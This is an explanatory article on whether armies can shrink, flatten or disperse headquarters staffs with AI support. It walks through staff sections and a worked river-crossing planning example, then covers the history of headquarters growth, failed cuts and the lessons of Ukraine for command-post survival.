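# Shrinking and flattening military headquarters staffs with AI

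## What does a military staff do, and what would it mean to replace part of it with AI?

A military staff is the group of officers and soldiers who gather information, plan and write orders for a commander but do not themselves command. A battalion may have about a dozen in the field, and a corps may have several hundred. Some officers and researchers now argue that armies should make these staffs smaller and give part of the work to artificial intelligence. They point to software that can write and summarise text, and to Ukraine, where large headquarters have proved easy to find and destroy. Some go further and argue that the basic staff structure, which dates from the Napoleonic wars, may no longer be valid. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report that view from the US Army War College but do not share it, because they judge present AI too unreliable to justify a major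 reorganisation.

### The staff and its sections

A commander is responsible for everything a unit does, but one person cannot keep track of everything in a unit of several thousand people, so the staff divides up that work. The US Army's *Staff Officers Field Manual* (1940) bases the organisation of a staff on the commander's duties, which fall into four groups: personnel, military intelligence, operations and training, and supply and evacuation.

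Those four groups are still the first four staff sections, the parts of a staff that each handle one function. Section 1 handles personnel, 2 intelligence, 3 operations and 4 logistics. The meanings of the higher numbers have changed over the years. In the U.S. Army's *FM 6-0* (2014), a manual on headquarters work that has since been replaced, 5 is plans, 6 is signals (radios and networks) and 9 is civil affairs (dealings with the local population). In ARSOF History's *The General Staff System*, 5 is civil-military operations. A letter before the number gives the level of command, or echelon: S for a brigade and below, G for a division and above, J for a headquarters of several services and C for a multinational one. "The S-2" is therefore the intelligence section of a battalion or brigade and, in everyday army speech, also the officer who runs it.

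Specialists such as the engineer and the air defence officer work alongside the numbered sections. In the basic model in Boise State University's *Staff Positions* (2014), an executive officer oversees them all. None of these people commands the fighting units. According to the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations*, a section head may issue an order in the commander's name only if authorized.

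Most of the staff are fairly junior. In a US brigade, a major typically heads a section, captains do much of the analysis and drafting, and sergeants, who have often served longer than the captains, maintain the maps, logs and reports. Battalion staffs are smaller and younger. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes the headquarters of a battlegroup of 600 to 1,200 troops as ten to fifteen people at folding tables. Its intelligence officer might be a captain with a few years' experience whom the commander has known for a few weeks. According to the U.S. Army's *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, inexperience on battalion staffs typically leaves one main planner to write a plan about movement and manoeuvre, with modest and uncoordinated contributions from everyone else.

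### One order, seven steps

The US Army's standard planning method, the military decision-making process, has seven steps, from receiving a mission to issuing orders. A river crossing is a good example because hardly any other operation depends on so many staff sections at once. In Defense News' *Bridging the gap* (2023), Colonel Aaron Cox, an engineer brigade commander, explained that building the rafts and bridges is manageable, but that it is hard to have the enemy's artillery reduced, the far bank clear, smoke in the air and the enemy's supply points under fire, all at one place and time.

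Suppose a brigade with 800 vehicles receives an order from its division at 06:00 on Monday to start crossing a river at 06:00 on Wednesday and take the hills beyond. The brigade and its figures are invented, but the steps and the fuel calculation below come from Army publications.

*Receipt of mission.* The operations section alerts the rest of the staff, and each function sends someone to the planning team. The executive officer draws up a timetable. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) limits a headquarters to one third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinate units, so the brigade has 16 of its 48 hours and must issue its order by 22:00 on Monday. A cautious executive officer first sets aside a quarter of the time for delays, which leaves the headquarters 12 hours.

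Each section meanwhile updates its running estimate, a continuous assessment of what is feasible, ruled out or at risk in the current plan as far as its own field is concerned. In the guide's logistics example, the brigade holds 200,000 gallons of fuel, enough for only 24 more hours of manoeuvre, so the section recommends asking for 400,000 more and setting a line beyond which nobody advances if the fuel does not come. The operations section then sends the battalions a short warning order with the type of operation, the general location and the first timings. This order is the first staff product, a term for any document the staff makes, whether a briefing, a summary, an estimate or an order.

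Not every headquarters manages to assemble a full planning team. According to the U.S. Army's *Staff Integration for Large-Scale Combat Operations*, planning cells in the 1st Armored Division had lasting ties to only one or two other functions. They lost time gathering improvised teams and often made hasty plans without the wider staff.

The staff then begins *mission analysis*, working out what the division's order requires. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, divides this work into 18 steps. The operations officer lists the tasks the order states and those it only implies, such as clearing the road to the river. The engineer counts the bridging equipment. The intelligence section studies the banks, the weather and the enemy, and marks where a crossing is possible.

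A staff planning a river crossing also has to consider where the enemy expects one. Before the failed Russian crossing of the Siverskyi Donets, Ukrainian forces knew that Russian doctrine favours crossing at river bends, and they looked for the likely sites, according to the U.S. Army's *Russian River Crossing Failure During the Battle of the Siverskyi Donets*.

Mission analysis ends with a briefing, a proposed mission statement and a list of criteria for judging plans the staff has yet to develop. The commander does a separate analysis at the same time, partly to check the staff's work against it.

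*Course of action development.* A course of action is a candidate plan, developed far enough for the staff to compare it with others. The planners, led by the S-3 or the S-5, produce a sketch and a written statement for each. For a crossing, they add a map overlay of the crossing area and a timeline. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Gap-Crossing Operations* (2008) includes samples of both. Here the planners develop two courses of action. The northern plan uses one bridge that passes 100 vehicles an hour, so the brigade needs eight hours to cross. The southern plan uses two such bridges and takes four hours, but the artillery and smoke must cover two sites.

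In *course of action analysis*, or the war game, the staff talk each plan through move by move, with the intelligence officer playing the enemy. They record the result in a synchronisation matrix, a table of what every function is doing at each stage. In the northern plan the leading battalions reach the hills 28 hours after the start, but a captain from the logistics section points out that they have fuel for only 24. The southern plan takes 22 hours. The engineer asks for a condition check of the kind the U.S. Army's *Condition Checks Wet Gap Crossings* recommends, so that nobody starts rafting until the assault troops have silenced the direct fire from the far bank.

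*Course of action comparison.* The planners rank the plans on the criteria from mission analysis and put the ranks in a decision matrix. Say there are two criteria, speed and exposure to enemy fire, with 1 for the better plan and 2 for the worse, so the lower total wins. The southern plan is faster but more exposed. If speed counts double, the southern plan scores (2 × 1) + 2 = 4 and the northern plan scores (2 × 2) + 1 = 5. If exposure counts double, the result reverses, and if the two count equally, the plans tie at 3. The result depends on the weights, and choosing them is a judgement about what this particular division needs in its current situation.

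*Course of action approval.* The staff brief the commander, who may choose a plan, change it or tell the staff to do more work. This commander chooses the southern plan, asks the division for the extra fuel anyway, and sets the limit of advance.

During *orders production, dissemination and transition*, the operations section writes the main order and every other section writes its own part. The engineer turns the timeline into an execution matrix for the bridging troops, while the executive officer looks for contradictions between the parts. At 22:00 the order goes to the battalions, whose smaller and younger staffs start on their own plans.

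Real staffs seldom follow the process this neatly. The Center for Army Lessons Learned reported in 2015 that trainers had seen the ability to carry out the process in detail decline markedly over a decade, and that units short of time often skipped steps, which tended to degrade the result. An official shortcut lets a commander under severe time pressure order the staff to develop only one course of action. The U.S. Army's guide rates this as the technique that saves the most time, but it leaves the staff with no alternatives to compare.

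### What the software would do

A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can write, summarise and answer questions. It builds its output piece by piece, each time predicting a likely continuation of the text so far. This process does not guarantee accuracy, so a fluent sentence about fuel may be wrong.

An AI agent is a language model that is given a goal and tools, which might be a search function, a map database and a spreadsheet, and carries out several steps without a person directing each one. A logistics captain could paste the division's order into a language model and get a summary back. The captain could also ask an agent to prepare the fuel section of the order, and it would look up the stocks, work out consumption, draft the text and save it for review. Wilcox and Metcalf use "agentic staff processing" to mean something more ambitious, in which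 machines make staff decisions autonomously in pursuit of an objective.

Advocates propose using AI for four kinds of staff task: finding relevant reports and extracting figures from them; summarising information for shift briefings and condensing long orders from higher headquarters; drafting the warning order and most of the final order; and generating and comparing courses of action. The last is the most ambitious. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that produces several courses of action for planners to consider. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, sees such tools as a way to speed up planning and relieve the staff, but warns at length against trusting their numbers, because courage, chance and the enemy's reactions cannot be reduced to metrics.

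In the river example, these four tasks account for most of Monday's paperwork, but not obviously for the captain's remark about the 24 hours of fuel. Some writers would leave remarks like that to the software too. In the thought experiment published on The Cove, an AI agent war-games each plan tens of thousands of times, warns a commander who is about to outrun the supplies, and plays the enemy to expose flaws. However, its author also worries that the commander would come to trust the agent over the young intelligence officer.

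### Four different changes

"A smaller headquarters" can mean at least four things, and people often argue for one using reasons that apply to another. Downsizing reduces the number of people in a headquarters. Flattening removes layers of rank or review between the commander and the staff who do the analysis. Dispersal spreads a headquarters over several small sites, but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people. Reach-back lets distant staff work for a forward headquarters over a network.

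Give the invented brigade a staff of 100 and one command post, the physical place from which a commander and staff work in the field. A captain's analysis passes through two reviewers, the head of the section and the executive officer, before the commander sees it. The brigade could make any one of the changes and leave the other three alone:

| | People on the staff | Reviewers between captain and commander | Sites in the field | Share of staff in the field |
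|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 2 | 1 | all |
| Downsizing | 70 | 2 | 1 | all |
| Flattening | 100 | 0 | 1 | all |
| Dispersal | 100 | 2 | 5 | all |
| Reach-back | 100 | 2 | 1 | 40% |

Downsizing starts with the authorisation document that lists each US unit's staff sections, people and equipment. Once a post is removed from the document, it eventually goes unfilled. Flattening removes a layer of review and can leave every post in place. For example, the captain briefs the commander directly, and the major who used to correct the captain's slides goes back to analysis. Dispersal keeps the same 100 people but splits them into five groups of 20, some kilometres apart, that talk by radio.

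In reach-back, officers who stay at home write estimates or orders for the part of the headquarters that has deployed. The U.S. Army's *36th Engineer Brigade Defender Europe '24 Lessons Learned* describes how the brigade sent its tactical command post, a small forward part of the headquarters, from Texas to Poland for an exercise in 2024. That move split the headquarters, but it would count as reach-back only if the officers in Texas did this work for the party in Poland.

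AI could support any of the four, or none. An agent that drafts orders might let 70 people do the work of 100, or let the same 100 develop three courses of action instead of one. It might also let a captain's analysis reach the commander without the major's edits. Wilcox and Metcalf distinguish spreading out command posts, which they treat as a matter of survival, from restructuring the staff, which they link to how fast a commander can decide.

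When a brigade does cut posts, a head count of 70 does not show what work it has lost. On Monday, the logistics captain produced a figure of 200,000 gallons and a paragraph for the order. The captain also sat through the war game and objected on hearing "28 hours". An army that replaces the captain with an AI agent has certainly replaced the first job, but may not have replaced the second. Each post on the list should therefore be judged by whether its holder only produces information or also tests it.

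## Why did headquarters grow, and why did earlier cuts not last?

British and American officers have complained about oversized headquarters since at least the Second World War, and most of the cuts they ordered did not last. Some people who have studied the record think staffs grow out of habit and would plan faster if they were smaller. Others think war keeps creating new work, so each cut leaves untrained people to fill the gaps in the next crisis.

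### From a few aides to nine branches

Historians usually trace the modern staff to Louis-Alexandre Berthier, later Napoleon's chief of staff, who divided the work of a French army headquarters among four departments in 1795. Prussia added the General Staff, a permanent body of specially trained officers who planned in peacetime and advised commanders in war. According to *Refining the Headquarters* (Fordham, 2022), a thesis by a serving Canadian major, the British began with the Prussian model. Their staff had separate branches for operations, personnel and supply.

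Headquarters staffs stayed small for a long time. George Washington acted as his own chief engineer and head of intelligence, as Siltman (2006) recounts in *Too Thin on Top*, a US Army War College paper. In 1862 Robert E. Lee ran a Confederate army with an assistant adjutant general, a military secretary, five aides, five clerks and some couriers. Small staffs did not always perform well. In the Boer War of 1899–1902, most British headquarters had improvised staffs that had hardly trained together, and the Australian Army Research Centre's *Primus inter pares vel primos* links this to poor command in the field.

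The US Army set up its General Staff in 1903 and adopted the sections G-1 to G-4 after the First World War. Britain changed to the same "continental" system in the 1980s, though one brigade commander went back to the old system for the Falklands War because his staff had not practised the new one. The continental list now has nine branches, including training, finance and "influence activities". Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes the present American staff as a 200-year-old Napoleonic model. That fairly describes the principle, but most of the branches are much newer.

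### What the head counts show

The longest series for one echelon covers the US division. Siltman, a colonel, collected these figures to argue that headquarters are too small.

| Division headquarters | People | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s, armoured | 515 | Headquarters battalion |
| 1950s, infantry | 670 | Headquarters battalion |
| Late Cold War | 875 | Also signals, security and extra posts for leading the army part of a joint force |
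| First draft of a new design, November 2003 | 940 | A centre at home and two deployable command posts |
| Largest draft, summer 2004 | 1,242 | Also a band |
| Approved design, by 2006 | 953 | Band moved elsewhere |

On paper the headquarters grew by 42 per cent from the 1950s infantry division to the approved design, but by only 9 per cent from the late Cold War. These counts are not directly comparable because they cover different mixes of planners, drivers, guards and radio operators, and the division's job also changed. The designers of 2003 expected the division to control an area of 350 by 350 kilometres. The division also lost its permanent artillery, supply and engineer brigade headquarters, whose staffs had helped with planning. Siltman therefore thinks the larger headquarters could do less. The Modern War Institute's *The Right Division for the Fight* adds the complication that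 the US Army organised itself around brigades after 2001 and is now returning to divisions.

There is no equally good figure for the world wars. General John Pershing sailed for France in 1917 with a staff of 190, including drivers and clerks, but that was the headquarters of a whole expeditionary force. Fordham reports that the headquarters of the British division sent to the Gulf in 1991 was roughly four times the size of its counterpart at the end of the Second World War.

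How much British brigade headquarters appear to have grown depends on who is counted. Fordham says that an armoured brigade headquarters grew by almost 25 per cent between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, to about 650 people. But 7 Armoured Brigade had 306 people in 1991, so 650 would be more than double. The 25 per cent figure fits only if the 2003 count is limited to the 383 people who worked in the command post itself. The same headquarters had 96 officers in 2003, although its official wartime establishment allowed for 42.

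Jim Storr, a former British infantry officer who has studied command posts since about 2000, estimated in *Ten Years Observing Command And Control* (2015) that many headquarters had more than doubled in size since around 2003.

The two camps also have fewer independent sources than publications. Fordham takes his 2003 figures from a British Army report by Storr. Siltman's adviser was the historian Conrad Crane, who later became one of the main critics of headquarters cuts.

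### Competing explanations

Defenders of large staffs usually point to new functions. The sociologist Anthony King makes the most developed version of this case in *Command in the Twenty-First Century* (2019), drawing on recent generals who found operations too complex for one person to direct. According to *Command*, a Times Higher Education review of the book, brigades could coordinate aircraft, artillery and missiles, but their headquarters were too small to handle information operations, local security forces and political talks, or to sustain a long campaign. Fordham adds that drones need people to interpret their imagery, and that divisions or even battlegroups may now coordinate the helicopters and jets that corps used to coordinate.

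Some of this growth clearly reflects real work. But complexity can also be a reason to delegate. One of King's witnesses, General Stanley McChrystal, concluded that his approval of operations was often a rubber stamp that slowed them down, and he gave more authority to local commanders.

Storr rejects the complexity argument almost entirely. He questioned it in *Command and Control (C2) Within the Land Component* (2000). In *Something Rotten*, a review of Storr's 2022 book, Roberts reports that Storr calls the added complexity of modern war mythical. Storr's favourite comparison is Normandy in 1944, where the Allies used voice radio and well-practised drills to bring the fire of up to 12 artillery battalions from three countries onto one target within five minutes. This shows that one difficult task did not need a large digital headquarters. It is weak evidence about local politics or cyber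 operations, but Storr argues that the few specialists a headquarters really needs fall far short of explaining its growth.

The Gulf War gives him some support. General Peter de la Billière, who commanded the British forces there, found officers from all three services arriving unannounced or unrequested. His chief of staff eventually worked out which ones the headquarters needed and sent the rest home.

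More information also makes more work. Storr writes that staffs in the Falklands War sent messages in Morse code, so they had to think hard about what subordinates needed to know. Storr adds that staffs with ample bandwidth paste in whole passages from higher headquarters instead of summarising them, and someone at the next level has to read them. Commanders who have once lacked intelligence or communications may also want a bigger headquarters as insurance, according to Logistics in War's *The headquarters snowball* (2017).

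Safe, static headquarters are another possible cause. In the Cold War, staffs expected to move their command posts often, which limited the posts' size. Storr thinks this limit disappeared in Iraq and Afghanistan, and he notes that naval and amphibious command posts had to stay small and are typically more effective. The timing fits the growth after 2003 but not the earlier growth, such as in 1991, when the British division's headquarters grew even though the division hardly stopped moving.

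Rank inflation explains the extra layers in headquarters better than it explains the extra people. Storr thinks almost nobody in a headquarters needs to be above the rank of major. He describes a real corps headquarters with a lieutenant general, two major generals, four brigadiers and numerous colonels. Of the senior officers, he would keep only the commander, a colonel as chief of staff and perhaps one other. He says senior officers above the majors often slow the work down or tell the commander what he wants to hear. He also blames coalitions, because more member nations mean more officers available to fill posts.

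C. Northcote Parkinson, a British naval historian, offered a more general explanation in 1955. Parkinson's law holds that work expands to fill the time available. He argued that officials like to acquire subordinates, who then make work for one another, so an office can grow even if its real task shrinks or disappears.

Many of Storr's stories fit the law well. A headquarters in Baghdad took six days to organise briefings so that a brigadier general could approve one community project. On the fifth day, somebody noticed that a militia was already doing the same thing. In Afghanistan, a chief planner wrote up to ten short orders a day, but only about one in fifteen changed the task of even a single infantry section. Storr claimed in his report on the 2003 campaign that 40 per cent of the staff did nothing useful, though Fordham introduces this figure as anecdotal. The law's weakness is that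 it can explain almost any growth after the event. To show that it applied, an army would have to remove the people and see whether any useful work stopped.

### Why each new section costs more than the last

Whatever starts the growth, each added section also creates more coordination work. If every section has to deal with every other, *n* sections form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Six sections form 15 pairs and twelve form 66, so doubling the sections more than quadruples the pairs. The nine branches of the continental system form 36 pairs, compared with 3 for Britain's three old branches.

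If each pair of sections needs to talk for ten minutes a day, each section in a headquarters with six spends 50 minutes a day talking to the others. With twelve sections, each spends 110 minutes. These totals exclude meetings of three or four sections and the time needed to write the order.

In 1975 the software engineer Frederick Brooks used this reasoning to explain why adding people to a late project can make it later, an observation now known as Brooks's law. New people need briefing, and everyone has more colleagues to consult. The number of possible pairs is an upper limit on the links a staff needs, because some sections, such as finance and weather, rarely need to talk to each other. A chief of staff or executive officer can also act as a hub, so that twelve sections need only twelve links. But then everything goes through one busy person, who may ask for a deputy and so add to the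 staff.

### Cuts that came back

In 1943 a US Army board proposed a new division design that would cut the strength of the headquarters company almost in half, mainly by removing guards, drivers, orderlies and vehicles. The band would guard the headquarters as an extra duty. Commanders in the field rejected the design, and the army settled on a compromise almost identical to the old design.

A British committee reporting on the 1940 campaign in Flanders called all formation headquarters too large. Field Marshal William Slim said the same of British and American headquarters in 1952 and suggested three remedies: take a flat percentage off everything, abolish whole sections, or remove one complete tier, such as all the captains or all the majors. The last of these would flatten the staff. Slim said that he imposed a flat cut on the War Office about once a year, which suggests that the cuts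 did not last. In 1970 a member of parliament asked for an inquiry into the 602 officers on command and district staffs in Britain, according to Hansard (1970). The minister replied that the officers had a considerable workload.

General Creighton Abrams, who became the US Army's chief of staff in 1972, came close to testing Parkinson's law. He set out to cut his operations staff in Washington from between 500 and 600 people to 395. It fell to about 350 with no apparent loss of capability, according to Crane and his colleague John Bonin in War on the Rocks' *The Next Task Force Smith*. Within a couple of years it had grown to more than 650. Abrams also closed two overseas headquarters that the army later had to rebuild.

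Crane and Bonin see this as evidence that cutting posts does not remove the work. It could equally support Parkinson, since the smaller staff seemed to manage. A record of which tasks the operations staff dropped at 350 and took back at 650 might settle the question, but the account gives only the totals.

Their wartime cases are stronger. On 10 September 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced a 15 per cent cut in all military headquarters staffs, then quietly withdrew it within days. Central Command, which ran the war in Afghanistan, had 1,199 people and soon borrowed 1,246 more. In Iraq in 2003, a corps staff of 280 took responsibility for the whole country after the invasion and eventually received authority for more than 1,000 people. Siltman explains that borrowed staff are a poor substitute because they often leave just as they have learned the job. At Central Command, Air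 Force officers left after 90 days, Army officers after 179 and Marines after 270.

Storr argues that armies misread why their headquarters fail. One British brigade headquarters performed poorly in 2003 after taking in many extra people at short notice. He blames poor training, but the army concluded that the headquarters had been too small and enlarged all the others. A British Army study after the invasion of Iraq found that headquarters close to their planned size were manageable, while those with unplanned growth had problems. Both sides agree that a staff works badly when strangers join at the last minute, but they disagree about whether the remedy is a larger permanent staff or a smaller one that refuses reinforcements.

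One way to make a cut work is to drop functions that another headquarters already performs. James Mattis, later US defense secretary, did this as a Marine general, running a brigade headquarters with 32 people when it could have had more than 200 in wartime. When he needed a lawyer, he used the Navy's. This method depends on the other headquarters keeping the staff it shares.

### What the auditors could not find

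The largest recent American cuts targeted the Pentagon, the service staffs and the regional commands, mostly by reducing their budgets. They are an imperfect guide to cutting the staff of a division in the field, but they have the best audit records because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined them.

GAO's *Defense Headquarters* (1997) found that the Pentagon understated its headquarters staff and costs, so even the starting numbers for cuts were poor. Criticism from Congress gave officials a reason to report low figures, and many believed they only needed to count people who made policy, allocated resources or planned for the future. GAO's *Defense Headquarters* (2012) found that spending, staff and the number of senior executives at headquarters and support organisations had grown since 2001.

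In 2013 the Pentagon ordered a 20 per cent cut to its headquarters. In reports over the next two years, GAO questioned how the Pentagon had decided what those headquarters needed. In The Washington Times (2015), GAO auditor John Pendleton said that when a process for setting requirements has so many gaps, it "really concerns you". Congress then required savings of at least $10 billion over fiscal years 2015 to 2019, and a 25 per cent reduction from a fixed baseline.

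A baseline is the recorded starting point for measuring a cut. Without one, almost any cut can look successful. A headquarters with 100 authorised posts and 90 people can abolish the ten empty posts and report a 10 per cent cut, although nobody has left. If it then borrows 15 people from elsewhere, its staff has grown to 105.

The Pentagon's first plan claimed savings of $5.3 billion. According to GAO's *Defense Efficiency Initiatives* (2017), the Pentagon's own internal assessment called them "not auditable", partly because nobody had established the baseline. By 2018 the Pentagon had identified only $9.2 billion of the required $10 billion and could not give a consistent figure for what it had already cut, according to Government Executive (2018). When GAO asked for the analysis behind the numbers, officials provided none and said they saw limited value in improving old estimates. GAO closed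 its recommendation as "not implemented". A later GAO report noted progress on baselines but found that savings were still not consistently documented. The problem persists, as at least three organisations facing new workforce cuts did not give Congress the required explanation, according to Defense One (2026).

Nobody knows how many people left or what work stopped, so the earlier cuts can't be shown to have failed, and neither side can use them as evidence.

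### The promise of the 1990s

Earlier technologies were also supposed to shrink headquarters staffs. In the 1990s the US Army began to link its vehicles, units and headquarters digitally under a programme called Force XXI, and the *Army Digitization Master Plan '96* (1996) set out how. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2005) described the hope that better communications would let headquarters be smaller and do more work. The article reports that headquarters did come to do more work, with divisions able to control far more battalions than before.

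In Storr's account, headquarters with digital systems became much bigger, took much longer to plan and tended to produce worse plans. A summary of a recent lecture, the Royal Signals Institution's *Something Rotten* (2026), makes the same criticism and describes staff work that follows the needs of the software instead of the commander's. These are one experienced critic's observations from years when coalitions also grew and command posts stopped moving, so they cannot show how much of the change was due to the computers.

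Computers could plausibly have made headquarters grow. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on military automation, argues that computers did not simply replace human thinking, because people had to design, connect, maintain and repair them. Fordham likewise found that laptops brought technicians into British headquarters. One officer under American command in Iraq needed extra equipment, and people to run it, to talk to his superiors.

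The US division redesign of 2003 shows how this happened. The first draft relied on technology so that most planning could be done at home, with only limited planning capacity in the field. Within months the designers had returned to the traditional sections and added almost sixty liaison posts. By the summer of 2004 the draft had 1,242 people, so they removed 181, mostly drivers and the soldiers who operated the computer systems. That left the planners to operate the systems themselves. The designers then put many of the drivers and operators back, and the headquarters the army approved had 78 more people than its Cold War predecessor.

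## Do drones and artillery require smaller staffs, or only smaller command posts?

The newest argument for cutting headquarters staffs, drawn from the war in Ukraine, is that an army with its staff in one large command post can lose them all in a single strike. In American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025), Benjamin Jensen writes that bloated staffs produce sprawling command posts, which artillery, missiles and drones can easily hit, and that AI agents can make staffs smaller and more effective. The war gives armies strong reasons to break up and hide their command posts but much weaker reasons to cut staffs, because most of what makes a post visible is equipment, and armies can protect the same number of people in several ways.

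### How an enemy finds and strikes a command post

An enemy searching for a command post often starts with its radio transmissions. The staff have to talk to their battalions, neighbouring units and higher headquarters. A receiver can measure the direction a transmission comes from, and lines drawn from two receivers some distance apart cross near the transmitter. Encryption hides the content of a message but not the direction it comes from. According to Wavell Room (2023), British doctrine assumes that an enemy is likely to detect a unit's communications as soon as the unit switches them on.

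Encryption doesn't always protect a message's content either. *Meatgrinder*, a study of Russian tactics (Watling and Reynolds, 2023), reports that a Russian headquarters once warned its units of a Ukrainian artillery strike because it had apparently decrypted the radio call for it.

A bearing is seldom precise enough to aim with. An error of one degree shifts the line by about 350 metres at a distance of 20 kilometres, so the enemy sends a drone to look. Much of the post's equipment can then give it away. *The Graveyard of Command Posts*, by three US Army officers (Beagle, Slider and Arrol, 2023), lists antennas, dozens of generators and vehicles, and everything needed to support them. Engines and generators also show up on thermal cameras at night. Together these traces are called the post's signature. At the National Training Center in California, the troops who play the enemy map the radio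 emissions of visiting brigades. In one of these images, the command posts and supply sites are the brightest areas.

The drone operator then passes on the target's coordinates. When Russian troops attacked the village of Artemivske in December 2022, operators sent targets to the commander of the assault group, who could order the group's own artillery to fire or hand the target to a higher headquarters. The choice of weapon depends on distance and on whether the target is moving. Howitzers can reach command posts near the front, and guided rockets and missiles can reach those further back. Lynch (2026) points out in *The Army Needs to Build Better Command Posts* that unguided artillery struggles to hit a moving vehicle, but one-way attack drones do not.

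### Chornobaivka

The standard example is Chornobaivka, a village with an airfield outside Kherson that Russian forces occupied from February to November 2022. Beagle and his co-authors count 22 attacks there in eight months on the headquarters of two armies, a corps, a division and a regiment, and on their subordinate units. They conclude that the loss of command and control sapped Russian momentum and ultimately led to the withdrawal.

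Some of this is well documented. A satellite image from 15 March 2022 shows a large fire and several destroyed aircraft at the airfield, and Russia did lose the area that November. The evidence about the headquarters is weaker. The article's sources are mostly Ukrainian officials and press reports that repeat their claims. For example, the claim about the corps also appears in *Command post of Russia’s 22nd army corps destroyed in Chornobayivka*, from Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform.

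Reports of dead generals need the same caution. Ukrainska Pravda's *Another general* (2022) reported that Oleksiy Arestovych, an adviser to the Ukrainian president's office, had announced the death of the commander of Russia's 49th Army at Chornobaivka. It also listed other senior officers whom Ukraine said it had killed, and noted that Russia had confirmed only one of those deaths. The list included Andrei Mordvichev, whom Beagle and colleagues described a year later as "nearly" killed.

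Even if every claim is true, it is hard to know how much the size of the staffs mattered. LB.ua (2022) reports that captured maps showed Russia had put the headquarters of almost all the units in its local force at this one airfield. Beagle and colleagues add that poor communications were one reason senior commanders had come so far forward. Smaller staffs would still have been at an airfield that Ukraine knew about and kept hitting.

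The officers make a good case that Russian incompetence alone does not explain the losses. They print an overhead photograph of a destroyed Russian position beside one of an American command post in training, and the layouts look similar. They also note that Ukraine achieved its results without a large air force or extensive long-range weapons.

### What headquarters did next

Ukrainian strikes with guided rockets in July 2022 pushed Russian headquarters back to more than 120 kilometres from the front. Watling and Reynolds found that this distance caused serious problems in the autumn, but that the Russians had largely solved them by winter. They spread their headquarters out, took over the Ukrainian telephone network in occupied territory and ran cables from it to their forward command posts. Brigade posts stayed closer, usually about 20 kilometres from the front and often in reinforced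 underground structures. None of these changes is a cut in staff, but the account relies on interviews and not on Russian records, so some staffs may also have shrunk.

Ukraine's Territorial Defense Forces wrote a manual on keeping battalion command posts undetected, and Ullrich and Moriarty (2024) passed it on to American units in *Lessons Learned from the Ukrainian Territorial Defense Forces*. In May 2026, Lynch, an operations analyst and former US soldier, reported that command posts in civilian buildings and underground had both been successful in Ukraine. He gives no loss rates, and his account is more general than the 2023 account.

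Distance probably protects a headquarters less than it did in 2022. Lynch told DefenseScoop (*Hiding in the spectrum*, 2026) that Ukraine now sends large numbers of drones over vast distances and can hit moving vehicles with them.

### From a smaller post to a smaller staff

The argument for a smaller, AI-supported staff has five premises: an enemy can detect large command posts; it destroys the posts it detects; a post therefore needs a smaller signature to survive; a smaller signature requires fewer people; and AI can do the work of the people removed.

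There is little dispute that drones and artillery require smaller command posts. A 2026 US Army doctrine note calls it "suicidal" to use the large, static posts of Iraq and Afghanistan against a modern enemy, DefenseScoop reports. But small posts can still be detected. Lynch writes that even a single truck moving near the front is likely to be spotted.

The second premise is only partly true. The enemy needs a weapon that can reach the post and get through its defences, and must think the target is worth the ammunition. Russia placed air defences around its main command hubs, and by 2023 they were intercepting a significant number of guided rockets. Lynch thinks an enemy will eventually hit any headquarters it can see, which is more convincing for a tent or truck than for a deep bunker.

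Besides reducing its signature, a command post can survive by moving out of range, going underground or blending in with its surroundings. Watling and Sylvia (2025), in *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, point out that every soldier now carries electronic equipment, so an army always has some presence in the radio spectrum. Radio silence is therefore unrealistic, but a command post can hide among the other signals. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the US 4th Infantry Division, told DefenseScoop that an enemy trying to find his command posts is now looking for "a needle in a stack of needles."

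The fourth premise is the weakest. *The Machine Staff*, a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, says that a smaller staff needs less equipment and emits less. This is true as far as it goes, but a moderate cut does not go very far. Take the invented brigade with a staff of 100, and suppose that every five people need one vehicle:

| | People | Sites | Vehicles at each site | People at risk in one strike |
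|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 30 per cent downsizing | 70 | 1 | 14 | 70 |
| Dispersal | 100 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Both | 70 | 5 | about 3 | 14 |

Beagle and colleagues suggest nodes of three or four armoured vehicles, which could pass for ordinary fighting vehicles. To fit into four vehicles at a single site, the brigade would have to cut its staff from 100 to 20. It could keep all 100 by spreading them across several sites of that size. Cutting staff may reduce radio traffic even less than it reduces the number of vehicles, since a staff of 70 still has to talk to the same battalions.

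Ellis's division is an example of equipment keeping a headquarters large. Ellis said that a year earlier the division had fought from three large command posts, mainly because the satellite dishes were there. Once it no longer needed the dishes, it could spread out.

Beagle and colleagues don't clearly support the fourth premise either, although their article is often cited for it. They call the command posts of the past two decades "overpeopled", but they propose bringing functions and data together without bringing the people together, and they set no target for a smaller staff. In their chart of trade-offs, they recommend "fewer personnel forward", which an army can achieve by leaving some of the staff at home. They also associate more people with higher endurance there, because a headquarters that works day and night needs enough people for shifts.

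Nothing that happened at Chornobaivka tests the fifth premise, that software can do an officer's work. Software also has its own signature. A model on a distant server needs a link that the enemy may detect or jam, and a model in the command post needs computers and electricity. Jensen himself calls for more computing power and for tests of AI-supported staffs under electromagnetic attack. If a brigade replaces 30 officers with AI agents, any extra antennas and generators count against the tents and vehicles it saves.

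### Ways to protect the same staff

Dispersal limits what one strike can destroy, but it does not necessarily save lives. Suppose the enemy has a 10 per cent chance each day of finding and destroying any given site. If all 100 staff work at a single command post, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing them all. If they are split among five sites of 20, the average loss is still ten people a day and the chance of losing at least one site rises to 41 per cent, but the chance of losing all five in one day drops to one in 100,000. Average casualties fall only if the smaller sites are also harder to find. The calculation assumes that the enemy finds each site independently, which would not be true if, for example, all five used the same distinctive radio.

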